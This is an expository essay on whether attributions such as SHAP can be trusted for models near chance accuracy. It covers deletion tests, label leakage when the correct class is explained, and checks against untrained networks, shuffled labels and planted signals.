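Many researchers will not interpret a model until its held-out score reaches some minimum. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, give the usual reason. Explanation measures describe a model, but people often use them to learn about the process that generated the data, and a model that fits this process badly misrepresents it. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome equal to $X_1^2 + X_2 - 5X_1X_2$ plus noise, fitted three models to it, and plotted each model's average output against each input. A linear regression had high errors on both training and test data, and its straight lines missed the true curves. A random forest had a low training error but a much higher test error, and its curves were noisy. A support vector machine had low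 errors on both, and its curves were closest to the true ones.

Brusini, Cruciani and colleagues (2024), in *XAI-Based Assessment of the AMURA Model for Detecting Amyloid-β and Tau*, followed the same reasoning in a medical study. They trained support vector machines to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease from scans of 48 white-matter tracts in the brain, and the best accuracy was 0.73. They calculated attributions only for the classification task that generally had the better results, and only on the most accurate of ten cross-validation folds (each fold is a tenth of the data, held out in turn for testing). They argued that poor classification would cast doubt on the attributions, because a model's accuracy limits how well an explanation can capture what the model has learned. But a fold can also score highest partly by chance. With 30 people per fold and two equally common classes,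 a model that guesses would have an accuracy of about 0.64 on the best of its ten folds.

*MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026) is a benchmark that compares ways of calculating Shapley values for data that vary over space and time, such as the movements of a walking person's joints. Its averages include a classifier only if its test accuracy is at least 0.05 above chance and at most 0.30 below its training accuracy. The first condition excludes classifiers that never learned the task, and the second excludes those that mainly memorised their training cases. POTR, a network that sorts patients into three classes of Parkinson's severity by their gait, had an accuracy of 0.374, below the required 0.383. Papillon and colleagues calculated no attributions for it, arguing that explaining a classifier that has not learned its task "grades noise".

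The rule is less clear-cut than it looks from these numbers. Each fold of the gait data held out one patient, so POTR's accuracy was measured on three people, and a shortfall of 0.009 could easily depend on who they were. The two networks that passed on the same data had overall accuracies of about 0.7, but only 0.24 and 0.31 on the first patient, below the chance level of one third. Their attributions for that patient still counted toward the averages. On simulated gait data, a small network passed with 79 correct answers out of 200 and would have failed with 76. A model that guessed would pass this test about 7% of the time.

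The limit on the training gap can also exclude a model that has learned something. One convolutional network got every training case right but only half the test cases, so it failed the second condition. Its test accuracy was still well above one third, so some of what it learned in training must have applied to new cases.

### Which claims need an accurate model

Requiring a model to be accurate before believing its explanation makes sense for claims about the data, but it discards evidence about how the model behaves. Molnar and colleagues themselves fitted a model to 20 noise inputs, and SHAP showed which inputs the model used, although none improved its predictions. They call permutation importance misleading for anyone who wants to know what the model relies on. If a bank discovers that its credit model is no better than guessing, rejected applicants still have good reason to ask whether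 their age or address affected the decision.

Low accuracy does not necessarily make an explanation a worse description of the model, either. For their simulated data, Papillon and colleagues could calculate each network's exact Shapley values and measure how far each explanation method's results differed from them. They published these errors even for the networks that failed their rule. The table shows the errors for three networks on the simulated gait data. The inputs are four time windows, and the explanation method is a standard one that fills hidden windows with values from other cases. The error is one minus the correlation with the exact values.

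| Network | Test accuracy (chance is 0.333) | Error of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Small network that receives window averages | 0.395 | 0.14 |
| Convolutional network | 0.365 | 0.20 |
| Transformer | 0.845 | 0.29 |

The explanations of the two weak networks were closer to the exact values than those of the accurate one. Some other methods did worse on the convolutional network than on the transformer, so weak models are not always easier to explain. Judging by these figures, though, a model's accuracy does not limit how faithful its explanation can be.

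Even an accurate model's explanations can be wrong about the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business studies that used SHAP or LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around a single case. They found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from these explanations. In simulations with a linear rule, the attributions often had the wrong direction or order, even when the model predicted well and the inputs were independent. One reason is that a SHAP value combines an input's effect with how far its value is from the average, so an input that raises the outcome has a negative SHAP value whenever it is below average. The researchers recommend using such explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data, then testing them by other means.

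A weak model can suggest hypotheses too. In simulations, some weak classifiers ranked disease-causing genes highly, and a strict performance threshold would have discarded those leads.

### Deletion tests at chance

Exact Shapley values are rarely available for real data, so researchers often check an explanation with a deletion test. They remove the inputs with the largest attributions first and measure how quickly accuracy falls. A steep fall suggests that the ranking is good. But if the model is already at chance, removing inputs generally doesn't lower its accuracy, so good and bad rankings can produce the same flat curve.

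If a model outputs the value of one coin, $x_1$, and ignores another, $x_2$, but the labels come from a third coin, its accuracy is 0.5. Accuracy stays at 0.5 whichever input we replace with random values, so it can't tell us which input the model uses. We can tell from the output instead, because replacing $x_1$ changes it by 0.5 on average and replacing $x_2$ never changes it. A test that measures this change therefore passes a ranking that puts $x_1$ first and fails the opposite ranking.

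In their deletion tests on real data, Papillon and colleagues recorded the probability of the class that the model predicted from the intact input, whether or not that class was correct. One test hides many different sets of inputs and correlates each set's total attribution with the fall in this probability. The other hides inputs one at a time, starting with the largest attribution, and averages the fall. Neither test requires labels, so both would have worked on POTR.

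The two tests can give conflicting results. For one gait network, with the patient's joints as inputs, the method that fills hidden joints with zeros had the highest correlation of the five methods, at 0.91. Yet its average fall in probability was -0.08, so hiding the joints with the largest attributions made the network slightly more confident in its prediction on average, although this varied widely between patients. A correlation also ignores the size of the changes and can be high even if the output hardly changes, so analysts should publish the size as well.

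The output may also change because the altered input looks unnatural, not because the model has lost useful information. One remedy that works for accurate models is to retrain the model on the altered data, but this tests a different model from the one being explained. It also usually measures accuracy, which is of little use when the model performs at chance.

### How explaining the correct class leaks the label

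Some tests do the reverse of deletion, keeping only the inputs with the largest attributions and checking how well the model does with them. These tests can make a useless model look excellent. A classifier has a separate output for each class, and if the analyst explains the output for the correct class in each case, the label influences which inputs remain. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) call this label leakage in *Don't be fooled* and prove that a few inputs chosen this way can predict the label better than all the inputs together.

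They give the example of a hospital discharge note that says a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might imply a 55% chance that the patient will return to hospital. Without the word "denies", the note seems to report chest pain, and the chance rises to 80%. If the patient did return and the analyst explains that outcome, "denies" gets a low attribution because it makes a return less likely.

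The proof uses two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second is always 0.5. The probability of a positive label is the average of the two. The explanation keeps $x_1$ if it makes the correct label more likely, and otherwise keeps only the second input, which implies a probability of 0.5. When $x_1$ is 0.1, the probability of a positive label is 0.3. If the label is negative, the explanation keeps $x_1$, and the correct label has a probability of 0.7, the same as with both inputs. If the label is positive, the explanation hides $x_1$, and the probability of the correct label rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The average log loss when $x_1$ is 0.1 therefore falls from 0.61 to 0.46, although hiding an input adds no information.

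The effect can be extreme for a model at chance. Suppose a model's inputs are ten coin flips, unrelated to the label, and each pushes the output slightly towards one of two classes. With all ten inputs, the model is right half the time. If we keep only the input with the largest attribution for the correct class, the model is right whenever at least one of the ten pushes towards that class, which is 99.9% of the time. If we use attributions for the predicted class instead, the model is still right half the time.

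Jethani and colleagues proved that an explanation that does not use the true label cannot produce this gain on average. Explaining the predicted class can still make that class look more likely than it is, because the explanation leaves out the evidence against it. In another of their examples, a model gives a patient a 52% chance of dying, and a busy doctor who reads only the highlighted parts of the notes misses the encouraging ones. They propose measures that take all the classes into account, including SHAP-KL, which scores a set of inputs by how close the model's probabilities with that set are to its probabilities with every input. On heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge notes, many standard methods that explained the correct class appeared to do better with a few inputs than with all of them, but SHAP-KL generally did not.

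Mean absolute SHAP avoids the problem when there are only two classes and their probabilities add up to 1, because switching classes changes only the sign of each SHAP value.

### Checks that do not need a good score

Instead of relying on a threshold, an analyst can run several checks that each rule out a different explanation for the result:

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| 1. Report several held-out scores with intervals | The model only seems to be at chance because of a coarse score or a small test set |
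| 2. Calculate attributions on held-out cases | The model depends on the input only around its training cases |
| 3. Repeat the training with different random seeds | The attribution is an accident of one training run |
| 4. Compare with untrained networks | The architecture gives the input this much credit without training |
| 5. Compare with models trained on shuffled labels | The same training gives the input this much credit when the labels are noise |
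| 6. Change the input and watch the output | The measure credits an input that the model ignores |
| 7. Plant a known signal | The model and the measure would have missed a signal of that size |

An accuracy of 0.52 on 400 cases has a 95% interval of about 0.47 to 0.57, so the model may be no better than chance or may have a small real advantage. The choice of score also affects which inputs seem to matter. In scikit-learn's diabetes example, four inputs have permutation importances more than two standard deviations above zero when the score is R², but only three do when it is the average percentage error. According to the documentation, such differences can be especially large when some classes are much rarer than others.

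The second check compares attributions on training cases with those on held-out cases, using all the folds, not just the best one. If an input's mean absolute SHAP is much smaller on the held-out cases, much of its influence probably comes from memorising. For the third check, the analyst retrains the model with a different random seed, which sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training cases. If an input ranks first in one run and fortieth in the next, its attribution in each run describes only that run. Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples, because every run trains on the same cases and may fit the same chance patterns.

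### Untrained networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the comparison with untrained networks to test explanation methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the explanation changed. They did this for all layers at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or for one layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights. A useful method's explanation should change, because the weights contain what the network has learned. Some popular methods did not depend on the weights or the training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

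Explanations for a trained and an untrained network can therefore be similar either because training changed little or because the explanation method is insensitive to the weights. To find out which, the analyst can try the method on an accurate model with the same architecture. If its explanations differ clearly from those of untrained networks, the method is sensitive enough, and the similarity for the weak model is evidence that training changed little. The comparison should include several untrained networks, because random weights can produce very different results, and use a numerical measure such as the rank correlation between attributions.

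The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation, one of the methods that had seemed insensitive, highlighted the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those it produced for a random network. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore work on another.

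### Shuffled labels

An explanation can beat those from untrained networks fairly easily, because training on any labels changes the weights, and even random labels can teach a network regularities of its inputs. Models trained on shuffled labels are a stricter comparison. *Permutation importance: a corrected feature importance measure* (Altmann et al., 2010) proposed this comparison for random forests. The analyst shuffles the labels, retrains the model and recalculates every input's importance, then repeats this many times. The analyst then compares each input's original importance only with that input's values from the shuffled runs. This corrects the bias toward inputs with many categories, because those inputs also get high values when the labels are shuffled.

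Suppose an input has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.12 in the original model. The analyst trains 99 more models, each on a new random order of the labels, and the largest value for that input is 0.09. If the labels had nothing to do with the inputs, the original order would be just one more random order, and the original value would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The probability that it comes first is 1 in 100, so the p-value is 0.01. In general, if $b$ of $m$ shuffled models have a value at least as large as the original,

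$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

which here is $(0+1)/(99+1) = 0.01$.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn against using $b/m$ instead, because it can give a p-value of 0. This error matters most when there are many inputs. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles, about 30 genes would have a p-value of 0 even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests would remove them. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that the formula is exact if no two shuffles are equivalent and none reproduces the original labels. Independent shuffles can repeat, which makes the formula's p-values slightly too large.

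Even with the right formula, 99 shuffles are too few to test many inputs separately. Among 1,000 useless inputs, about ten would have a p-value of 0.01 by chance. Dividing the usual limit of 0.05 by 1,000 to correct for this would require at least 19,999 shuffled models. The analyst can instead use 99 shuffled models and record the largest attribution of any input in each. An original attribution larger than all 99 maximums has a p-value of 0.01 even after allowing for the number of inputs. Inputs with many categories would tend to produce these maximums, so the analyst should first put the inputs on a common scale.

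The comparison is fair only if the shuffled models get the same treatment as the original. If the analyst tuned the original model's settings or averaged its attributions over ten seeds, the shuffled models need the same tuning and averaging. This takes a lot of computation for large networks.

This test makes the judgement depend on the labels again, because its p-value compares a model trained on the correct labels with models trained on wrong ones. Unlike permutation importance, it does not require the model to predict well, so a model could pass and still score at chance on held-out data, for example because the relationship it learned is reversed there.

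A small p-value is evidence that the labels are related to the inputs, but not necessarily to the input in question. An input can receive a high attribution because it is correlated with one that matters. The relationship may also be an artefact of how the researchers collected the data. If one hospital treated most of the sick patients, a model may learn to recognise that hospital's scanner. Shuffling the labels would break this link just as it would break a medical one.

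### Changing an input and planting a signal

The sixth check is whether the model itself uses the input. The analyst changes the input in a realistic way, keeps everything else the same and watches the output. In the discharge note, replacing "denies" with "reports" would be better than deleting the word, because a doctor might also write the new sentence. If the output changes, the model depends on the input. If it doesn't change in any of a wide range of such tests, the attribution probably comes from the input's correlation with other inputs or from the way the measure fills in missing values.

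The last check is for signals that the analyst might have missed. The analyst adds an artificial input with a known relationship to the label, retrains the model and checks whether the new input gets a large attribution. This could be the input described earlier, which allows an accuracy of 53% and is hidden among 999 noise inputs. A simple linear classifier would almost always give it the largest weight with 10,000 training cases, but only about 7% of the time with 1,000. Finding that no real input stood out would therefore be informative in the larger study, where an effect of that size would probably have been visible, but almost uninformative in the smaller one.

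A planted signal should resemble the effect the analyst is looking for. A model may detect an input that acts on its own but miss two inputs that matter only in combination, so a successful test with a single planted input does not show that the model could detect an interaction.
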